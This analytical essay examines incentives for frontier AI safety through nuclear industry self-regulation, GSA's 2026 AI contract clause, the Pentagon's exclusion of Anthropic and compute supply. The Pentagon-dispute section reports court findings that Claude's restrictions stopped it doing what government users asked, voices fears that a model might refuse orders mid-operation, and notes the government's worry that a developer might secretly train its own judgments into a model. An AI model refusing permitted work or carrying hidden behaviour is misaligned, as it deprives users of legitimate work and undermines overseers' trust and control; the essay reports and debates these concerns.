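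These figures compare the industry with its own past. Every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to show what would have happened without it. The NRC also reformed itself after Three Mile Island. A *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear power, reports the book's case for better methods of calculating risk and adds that operators gained experience while the technology matured.

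Ownership also changed around 2001, when utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that kept the profit from any extra power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the rest, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the ones that were sold. The safety measures included fires, events that could start an accident, and serious enforcement action by the regulator (LSE, 2014). Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram associated deregulation and consolidation with a rise of 10 percentage points in operating efficiency (NBER, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*). If that applied to half the reactors, it would account for about 5 points of the industry's 28-point rise in output.

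Hausman's result isn't evidence against INPO, because INPO inspected both groups. It does suggest that INPO's job was easier because much of what it asked for also made money, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. C in the compliance condition was therefore small, and for some practices negative. INPO very likely deserves a substantial share of the credit, given how closely it inspected and what it did at Peach Bottom, but nobody has measured that share. Its record is weak evidence that the same pressures could make companies accept a large and lasting loss.

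### Whether frontier AI has the same features

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than the nuclear industry had, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. They also share a reputation to some extent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's standing, and proposes a specialised mutual insurer for a few major developers. But a shared reputation doesn't guarantee better conduct. Chemical companies had one too, and the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that their joint safety programme did not make members improve.

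*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists reasons why other industries would struggle to copy INPO, including that nuclear utilities had all been frightened by a single crisis, used essentially identical technology, had no trade secrets, served separate regions, and competed less. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, which did not usually happen to a utility that closed a reactor for repairs. AI developers also could not easily staff inspections with one another's engineers, who would learn how a competitor trains its models. Independent evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed would avoid that problem, but someone would have to find enough of them with the right expertise.

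Reactors stay in one place and change slowly, so an insurer can learn a good deal by inspecting them every two years. Data centres don't move either, but an insurer would learn little about the software running in one by visiting it. A developer can train a model in one place and run it in another, and may replace it within months.

AI developers' lack of cohesion may be less of an obstacle, since the nuclear industry was not close-knit before 1979 either. According to Rees, quoted by the Oil Spill Commission, officials said each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". Ellis credited the change partly to one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

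The lack of a compulsory regulator is harder to make up for. INPO promoted professional norms before regulators wrote them down, and Arbel cites it as proof that an industry can develop a safety culture before the law requires it. But all INPO's members already needed a federal licence to run a reactor. In the United States, a company can train and release a frontier model without a federal licence, so no agency backs an industry body as the NRC backed INPO. The European Union's AI Act comes closer because it binds developers whether or not they volunteer.

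The Oil Spill Commission said the government could give an offshore drilling safety institute similar backing by making membership a condition of access to the seabed, which the government manages. The US government owns nothing comparable that every AI developer needs, but it decides which models its own agencies buy.

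## Safety conditions in government contracts

A government can refuse bids from companies that fall short of a safety standard, give safer bidders a higher score, or write safety duties into the contract. These procurement conditions, which are requirements a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract, differ in who checks the supplier and in what the supplier loses after a breach. In autumn 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, adopted a contract clause for AI. Most of the clause protects the government's data, and very little of it concerns how developers build frontier models.

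### Eligibility, scoring and contract terms

An eligibility rule shuts a company out before anyone compares bids. In the United States, the contracting officer, who runs the purchase and signs for the government, must first find that a bidder is "responsible", which covers its finances, record and integrity. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires GSA's officers to tell a bidder why it failed, so that it can correct the problem before its next bid. Unless the failure was about money or capacity, they must also inform the official who can ban companies from new federal contracts for a period (debarment).

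A company facing debarment has 30 days to respond and can ask for a hearing on disputed facts. Officers should avoid rejecting a bidder repeatedly over the same past performance, because that would amount to debarment without the procedure. In the compliance condition, these protections lower q, the chance that a compliant developer loses the benefit anyway, but they also make exclusion slow.

A scoring factor lets a careless developer compete but puts it at a disadvantage. Agency staff judge the bids, and a losing bidder can challenge the award, so rivals have a reason to look for false safety claims. How much the factor matters depends on its weight. Suppose an agency marks two bids out of 100:

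| | Performance | Price | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer A** | 95 | 70 | 20 |
| **Developer B** | 80 | 80 | 90 |

If performance counts for 60 per cent, price for 30 and safety for 10, B wins by 81 points to 80. If the agency moves 5 points of weight from safety to performance, A wins by 83.75 to 80.5. US agencies more often rate bids in words rather than numbers and weigh them by judgement, which makes it even easier for a strong model to outweigh poor safety. A score also has no effect after the award, so if B promised extra testing and then dropped it, B would lose nothing unless the contract also required the testing.

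Contract terms apply for as long as the contract runs. The agency often relies on the supplier to report its own breaches. When it learns of one, it can demand a correction, stop ordering, or terminate the contract for cause, and a termination can count against the supplier in later bids.

The False Claims Act penalizes dishonesty at any of these stages. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such suits could help with AI, since a developer's employees know far more about its testing than a contracting officer does.

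A company can be liable for fraud without having signed a certificate. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court accepted that a request for payment can mislead by leaving out a serious breach. But the breach has to be material to the government's decision to pay, and the Court treated an agency's continued payment despite actual knowledge of a breach as strong evidence that the breach was not material. An agency that knows of a breach but keeps paying because its staff like the model therefore weakens any later fraud case.

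An explicit certificate would make a false claim easier to prove, but Koses notes that GSA's regulation cannot require certifications from bidders or contractors unless a federal statute on the subject allows it.

### How GSA's clause changed during 2026

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026. The draft covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. It gave the government a licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose", and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of a company's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon had recently made a similar demand of Anthropic.

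Procurement conditions can reward less caution as easily as more. Under the draft, a safeguard could have been a breach of contract. If a developer's own rules stopped its model from helping with some lawful kind of surveillance, for example, the developer might have had to remove that restriction for government users, although it would not have had to retrain the model. The draft also made suppliers report any change that weakened their guardrails, the measures that limit what a model will do. A developer could therefore have had to warn the government about weaker guardrails while also supplying it with a system that ignored some of them.

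The draft also banned foreign AI systems and components, and made the main contractor responsible for every company behind the AI it supplied. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The law firm thought this company would in effect be certifying that its AI provider complied with the whole clause. Such a small customer has little power to make a frontier developer change anything.

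After objections from industry, GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared it with the March version in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA had removed the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals. The clause now applied only when a large language model (LLM) processed government data, and suppliers had to "maximize" their use of American models rather than use them exclusively. The revision was stricter about the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", which demand truthfulness and political neutrality. Suppliers now had to ensure that they met these principles, whereas the March version had required only commercial efforts to do so.

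The June revision also came closest to regulating developers themselves. It divided the supply chain into four roles, from the company that trains a model to the one that delivers the finished product, and gave each its own duties. It also protected suppliers from having to reveal model weights or source code, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A supplier accused of breaching the neutrality principles would get written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it owed the government anything for shutting the system down.

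GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and commenters disagreed about whom the clause should bind. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to limit it to LLM developers, because most companies that only provide services built on LLMs probably could not comply. Nvidia argued instead that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. The final version drops the four roles and gives a subcontractor duties only if it handles government data.

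### What the final clause requires

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Because it is part of GSA's own regulation, it also excludes AI that agencies buy without going through GSA.

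| Term | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Delete government data, and models customised with it, when the contract ends | Government data |
| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Whichever duty the supplier violated, most often one about data |
| Report a material weakening of guardrails, accuracy or performance within seven days | The model in use |
| Make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement model for 30 days before retiring a major version, or 15 for a minor one | Continuity of service |
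| Let the government test for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | The model in use |
| Let the government suspend its use of the model at any time | Continuity of service |
| Make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy and objectivity | How the developer builds the model |

Only the last of these terms plainly concerns development, and it is about giving accurate answers. Neither Will nor the Wiley summary describes any duty to test before release whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to protect its weights from theft, or to delay a release when the results are bad. A developer could meet GSA's terms in full without taking any of these steps, which are the expensive parts of a frontier safety standard.

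The seven-day notice is the term most relevant to safety. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the supplier must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found. Zava points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the government may hear about it only after its employees have been using the weaker model for some time.

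The notice is also a poor guide to how safe a model is, because it covers only changes to guardrails. A developer that loosens strong guardrails has to report it, even though a developer that never had any does not have to report anything. If agencies reacted badly to every notice, developers would have a reason to start with weak guardrails. GSA could avoid this by also setting a minimum level of guardrails.

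The government may run its own automated tests on the system as employees use it, and the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools. This power is useful because suppliers can't substitute a report on another version of the model. But testing the finished product cannot show whether the developer's security would stop a thief from copying the weights, or how the company uses more capable, unreleased models. A right to test raises p, the chance that a developer loses the benefit after a breach, only if an agency uses that right and has people who can design good tests and act on the results.

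The government can now suspend use at any time. In June, its right was narrower, and it could suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The change makes it easier to drop a careless developer, but just as easy to drop a careful one for reasons unrelated to safety, so q may rise as much as p.

Observers had a similar worry about the clause's political terms. GSA removed the list of unbiased AI principles, but suppliers must still document their testing against those principles on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quoted Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who was unsure what that phrase meant and feared officials could use it to reject a supplier over content they deemed ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the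 final version left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts had. Dropping suppliers for political reasons would also raise q.

If a supplier breaches the clause and the government terminates for cause, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 per cent of the affected order. For a $10 million order that is at most $2.5 million, which would hardly matter to a leading developer, so the loss of future business is the larger threat.

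The clause's reach also depends on who hosts the model. If an agency buys directly from a developer, the developer is the contractor and has to comply. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the developer never handles the agency's data, the developer appears to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor. The cloud company would then have to notify the government of changes the developer makes, but the clause would not require the developer to tell the cloud company about them.

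GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its rules that lasts until the agency withdraws it or puts it through formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the set of long-term contracts from which agencies order commercial products. On 27 November, Zava still described the clause as a deviation, with formal rulemaking to come.

Government-wide rules are less advanced. In June the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rules, proposed changes to the parts on information technology and supply chain security (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Friday Flash*, 2026). In late October lawyers and companies were still urging the council to set standards for AI in procurement (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026).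 No federal acquisition rule covered even agencies' own use of AI to evaluate bids.

### Whether buying rules change what suppliers do elsewhere

A procurement condition would do more for safety if developers applied it to all their work. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found a similar effect in construction in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). They compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction, with similar cities that had no such rule. They also used other statistical methods to allow for the possibility that greener places were more likely to adopt one. The rules led private builders in the same cities to use LEED more, even though they were exempt. More local building professionals also gained expertise in the standard.

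Simcoe and Toffel's explanation was that green building needs several groups to invest at once. Architects have little reason to learn a standard that clients don't request, and clients hesitate to request one that few architects know. A city can get both started by requiring the standard for its own buildings. Government demand for AI evaluations might similarly pay for evaluators and tests that banks and hospitals could then use. The study is weaker evidence that purchasing rules could lead a company to hold back a profitable product, because private builders who adopt LEED also get a building with lower energy bills and a label to show tenants.

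The spillover also depends on whether a supplier can cheaply provide the government with a separate version. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it to many customers, so a condition on training or pre-release testing would affect all of them. Guardrails are easier to vary, so a developer could give federal users a carefully configured version and leave its other products unchanged.

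Contractors can limit how much of their business is subject to the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It covers the systems that hold or protect sensitive defence information, so a company can put that information on a separate network and have assessors examine little else.

CMMC is also the best guide to how long a certification scheme takes to introduce. Defence contractors had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but largely vouched for their own compliance. The department announced in 2019 that it would start certifying them. It released a first version of the scheme in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one in November 2021, and began putting the new requirement into contracts only on 10 November 2025, with three more years to phase it in. Many contractors could assess themselves during the first year, and the department scheduled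 wider use of outside assessments from November 2026.

The checks become stricter as the information becomes more sensitive. At the lowest level, a company assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements. At the middle level, it must meet all 110 requirements, and in most cases an outside assessor checks every three years. At the highest level, government assessors check 24 more. The department expected more than 200,000 companies to need some level of CMMC, and about a third of them to need an outside assessment. A senior official at each company must also affirm every year that it still complies. A knowingly false affirmation exposes the company to liability under the False Claims Act.

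MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, illustrates why the department stopped relying on self-reporting by companies. In January 2021 the company reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. The company corrected its report only in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case that a whistleblower had brought.

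The first contracts requiring CMMC came about six years after it was announced, even though its 110 requirements already existed. Frontier AI has no equally settled list of requirements. It has far fewer companies to assess, which should save time, but each assessment would be harder. It is too early to tell whether outside certification has made defence contractors more secure.

### A clause that would reward frontier safety

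GSA took about seven months to go from its first draft to a binding clause, so the government can act faster than it did with CMMC if it is willing to use a deviation. A clause meant to reward frontier safety might contain the following terms:

1. **Coverage:** The clause binds the developer of any frontier model that an agency uses, including a model that another company hosts.
2. **Duties:** Before releasing any frontier model to anyone, the developer has independent evaluators test it for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour. It also protects the weights to a stated level and reports serious incidents.
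3. **Proof:** The evaluators send their findings to a federal technical body, and a senior executive affirms every year that the developer has met its duties.
4. **Breach:** The developer gets written notice and 30 days to correct the problem. After that agencies place no new orders, but may keep using the model for six months while they move to another.
5. **Waivers:** Only the head of an agency can grant one, for a fixed period and with published reasons.

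The first term departs from Nvidia's principle, because an agency's data may be unrelated to the risk a model poses to everyone else. The second covers all of a developer's frontier models, so the company cannot comply only for its federal customers. The second term could refer to a published level of audit instead of describing the tests. The executive's statement would make a False Claims Act case easier to bring, but GSA would need authority to require it. Written notice and time to correct a problem, which GSA included in its June draft, would keep q down by giving a compliant developer a chance to show that the government was mistaken.

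Safety conditions in government contracts would not influence a developer that sells nothing to the government, because the value of the benefit to that developer, S, is zero. This may be the case for developers that give away their models' weights, sell only to consumers, or sell only abroad.

Congress could broaden the clause by barring federal contractors from using non-compliant models anywhere in their business. It passed a similar rule in 2018, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. Under such a rule for AI, a developer with non-compliant models could lose sales to thousands of large companies. The rule would also be expensive to enforce, and GSA took the opposite approach when it exempted contractors' internal use of AI.

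Even for developers that sell to the government, S may be small. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that in October 2026 GSA agreed new terms with Anthropic, giving agencies 40 per cent off usage of its Claude models with no minimum purchase. Suppose agencies' usage of a model would come to $500 million at list prices, and serving them costs the developer $200 million. The developer's profit is $300 million at list prices but only $100 million after a 40 per cent discount. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the discount reduces the incentive to comply from $210 million to $70 million. Both amounts are less than the $400 million that the developer in the earlier example would have spent on testing and security, which excludes any profit lost to delay.

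The government gives up some of its influence over safety when it bargains for a low price. It could instead pay more to developers that meet the standard, although taxpayers would bear the cost. Federal contracts may also be worth more to developers than the direct profit if other customers treat them as a sign of quality.

If the developer of the best model does not comply, staff at agencies that want that model will have to use a worse one, and will press for a waiver. A leading developer can foresee this, so its p may be low however strict the clause looks. A marginal developer, close behind the leaders and easier to replace, would have to take the threat more seriously. The clause could therefore have the least effect on the developers with the most capable models.

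Making waivers public and temporary would help a little, because an agency head would have to defend each one. Making it easier to switch suppliers would probably help more. GSA's March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats that another system could read. GSA wrote that term to avoid dependence on one supplier, but an agency that can move its work to another model within weeks also has less reason to ask for a waiver.

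## What the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows about contract leverage

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company refused a contract term. The Pentagon was using its power as a customer to get fewer restrictions on a model, whereas a safety condition would use that power to require more caution. The case still gives some idea of how hard a government can press a frontier developer, and how much a developer may give up before it yields.

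### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to enforce these limits, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a prohibited use.

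During talks about a new deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

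On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either treat it as a danger to national security and designate it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

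### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). A district court in California heard the challenge to the other measures. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of that court temporarily blocked those measures. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to temporarily block the designation under the 2018 law. The two courts also reached opposite final decisions.

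| Measure | Whom it affected | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order of 27 February | Military contractors, in all their business | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
| Designation under a law dating from 2010 | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |

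The courts could reach different outcomes partly because the laws define the risk differently. The older law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon's exclusion stands until the court agrees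 to rehear the case.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that a supplier could disable a model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. In his view, the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law and a role in approving operations. Anthropic had also criticised the department in the press, and one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

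The complaint about approving operations came from a December 2025 meeting. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The operation was the capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use.

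Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. They did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the military needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic decides in training how each one behaves.

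The court was concerned that a model might refuse an order at a critical moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court also noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

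Anthropic argued that the Pentagon should have considered milder measures. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow and expensive review of how every contractor used Claude. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. The company's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later saw the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it, and lost.

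### Anthropic's case and the dissent

Lin reviewed much the same events and found little sign of a real security risk. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government had also retreated from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

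Testing addresses part of the majority's worry about new versions. It cannot cover every task, so a refusal could still surprise a commander, but that is true of any developer's model. The majority could reply that Anthropic, unlike other suppliers, had announced that it opposed certain uses and might train Claude accordingly. But the military can plan for a supplier's limits more easily if the supplier states them openly.

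Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two prohibitions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Nobody in the government had raised a supply chain designation until the dispute reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". The D.C. Circuit's explanation, that the government acted because of the refusal, fits the ultimatum well but fits that email less well, since an official who thought a supplier might sabotage military operations would be unlikely to be close to signing a contract with it.

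Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought the statute required deception or subversion because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Under that reading, an honest contractor who openly enforces limits on a product would not qualify for the designation. Henderson also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

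Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could have stopped buying Claude without designating anyone. The D.C. Circuit agreed on this point, which matters for safety conditions. The dispute was over how much further the Pentagon could go.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Spread evenly over two years, its $200 million comes to $100 million a year. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, roughly what it would earn in a year at its current pace, rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion in early May. The contract was therefore worth at most 0.7 per cent of annualised revenue when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and 0.2 per cent about ten weeks later.

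Most of the revenue Anthropic risked losing came from customers other than the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that if the full set of bans stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract. Anthropic is exposed to this pressure because it sells mainly to businesses. PitchBook (2026) put business customers' share of its revenue at 80 per cent in June, with more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year, and some of those customers also sell to the government.

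Before any court had ruled, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risk of being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Contractors may still avoid Anthropic more than the surviving designation requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

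Anthropic's forecast of billions in losses calls for some caution because the company made it while asking a court for relief and assumed bans that Lin blocked after less than a month. Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions, according to Reuters. Its revenue more than tripled over the same months, so the exclusion didn't cripple the company, although revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, in an order quoted by WFMD.

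In its share sale prospectus, Anthropic warns of harm beyond the loss of one customer. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports the company's warning that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce revenue, disrupt the business and damage its reputation. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) adds that the warning also covers relations with partners. According to Nolan, the filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk. During the dispute, Trump called the people running Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused Amodei of duplicity.

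Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy, so the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of how large the loss is likely to be. They do suggest that a government's displeasure can affect a developer's relationships with private customers even where no rule requires those customers to leave.

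### How much leverage the Pentagon had

The Pentagon showed that it could do without a leading developer's models, though doing so had drawbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That took less than four months. The Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

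Even so, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model around the time the company announced it in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. The agency is part of the department that had excluded Anthropic. Mythos has unusual hacking ability, and Anthropic offered it for defensive work. The agency's use of it supports the suspicion that officials will make exceptions to contract rules for the most capable models.

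Despite its reach, the threat did not change Anthropic's mind. In the compliance condition, the Pentagon's "standard" was the term allowing any lawful use, and C was the harm to Anthropic from accepting it, including damage to its principles and to its standing with staff and customers. If the company believed its own forecast, avoiding that harm mattered more to it than the profit on several billion dollars of sales. It may also have expected the courts to block most of the punishment, as Lin did, in which case it was risking much less.

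The ultimatum may also have been a poor incentive. A threat works only if yielding makes the company much less likely to be excluded. In court the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have saved the company. If that is right, Anthropic had little to gain by yielding. The D.C. Circuit's finding that the refusal caused the exclusion implies the opposite. Officials who want a threat to change a supplier's conduct would do better to state exactly what the supplier must do and promise to demand nothing more.

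The government's demands may also change. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two prohibitions under one contract and called them intolerable a few months later. GSA put similar "any lawful" language into its draft clause in March and took it out in June. Developers will put less value on a reward for adopting a safeguard if the next administration might punish them for it, particularly when the safeguard takes years to build into training and security.

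The dispute was about what a customer may do with a finished model, so Anthropic's refusal is not evidence that contracts cannot sustain a shared safety standard. Nobody asked Anthropic to test less, protect its weights less carefully or release models sooner, and its rivals were not relying on its prohibitions to lower a risk they all faced. Anthropic also had unusually strong reasons to refuse, since it told the court that giving way would erode its founding purpose. A developer without that commitment to a founding purpose might accept extra testing for a contract worth far less.

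A later administration could try to use the majority's reading of the 2018 law to promote safety. If the law covers manipulation by any person, it might allow the Pentagon to exclude a developer whose security is so weak that outsiders could tamper with its models. The law would be much harder to apply to a developer that only skipped tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model can help with a biological weapon while working exactly as its customer wants.

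## Computing power, chips and cloud access

A frontier developer can lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep growing, but it cannot train or run a model without computing power, or compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Because few companies can supply that much, access to compute could be a strong reward for careful developers, but those suppliers earn a great deal from the customers they would have to turn away.

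### Who could refuse service

The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce most of the world's AI chips, which companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Cloud companies and other data-centre owners install the chips and rent out compute to developers.

Companies at the start of the chip supply chain cannot easily cut off a single developer. If TSMC stopped making an Nvidia chip, every developer that uses the chip would suffer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to data-centre owners, so it could exclude a developer only by restricting whom those owners serve. A cloud company, however, knows who its large customers are and can cut off one without affecting the rest.

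Lenders could also refuse to finance chips and data centres for developers that don't meet safety standards. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips and the data centres that house them. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, has conditionally agreed to support much of the chip financing if Anthropic stops paying. Governments can influence access to computing power at several points, because they grant export licences and building permits and own land.

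### How much compute the developers rent

Anthropic's prospectus shows how far ahead a developer commits itself. By November 2026 the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, with $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). In the third quarter it spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure, as Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its four largest cloud arrangements differ in how easily it can leave them:

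| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to correct | Shareholder, customer, rival |
| **Amazon** | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct | Shareholder, lender, customer, rival |
| **Microsoft** | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity never delivered | Shareholder, customer, rival |
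| **SpaceX** | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Owner of xAI, a rival |

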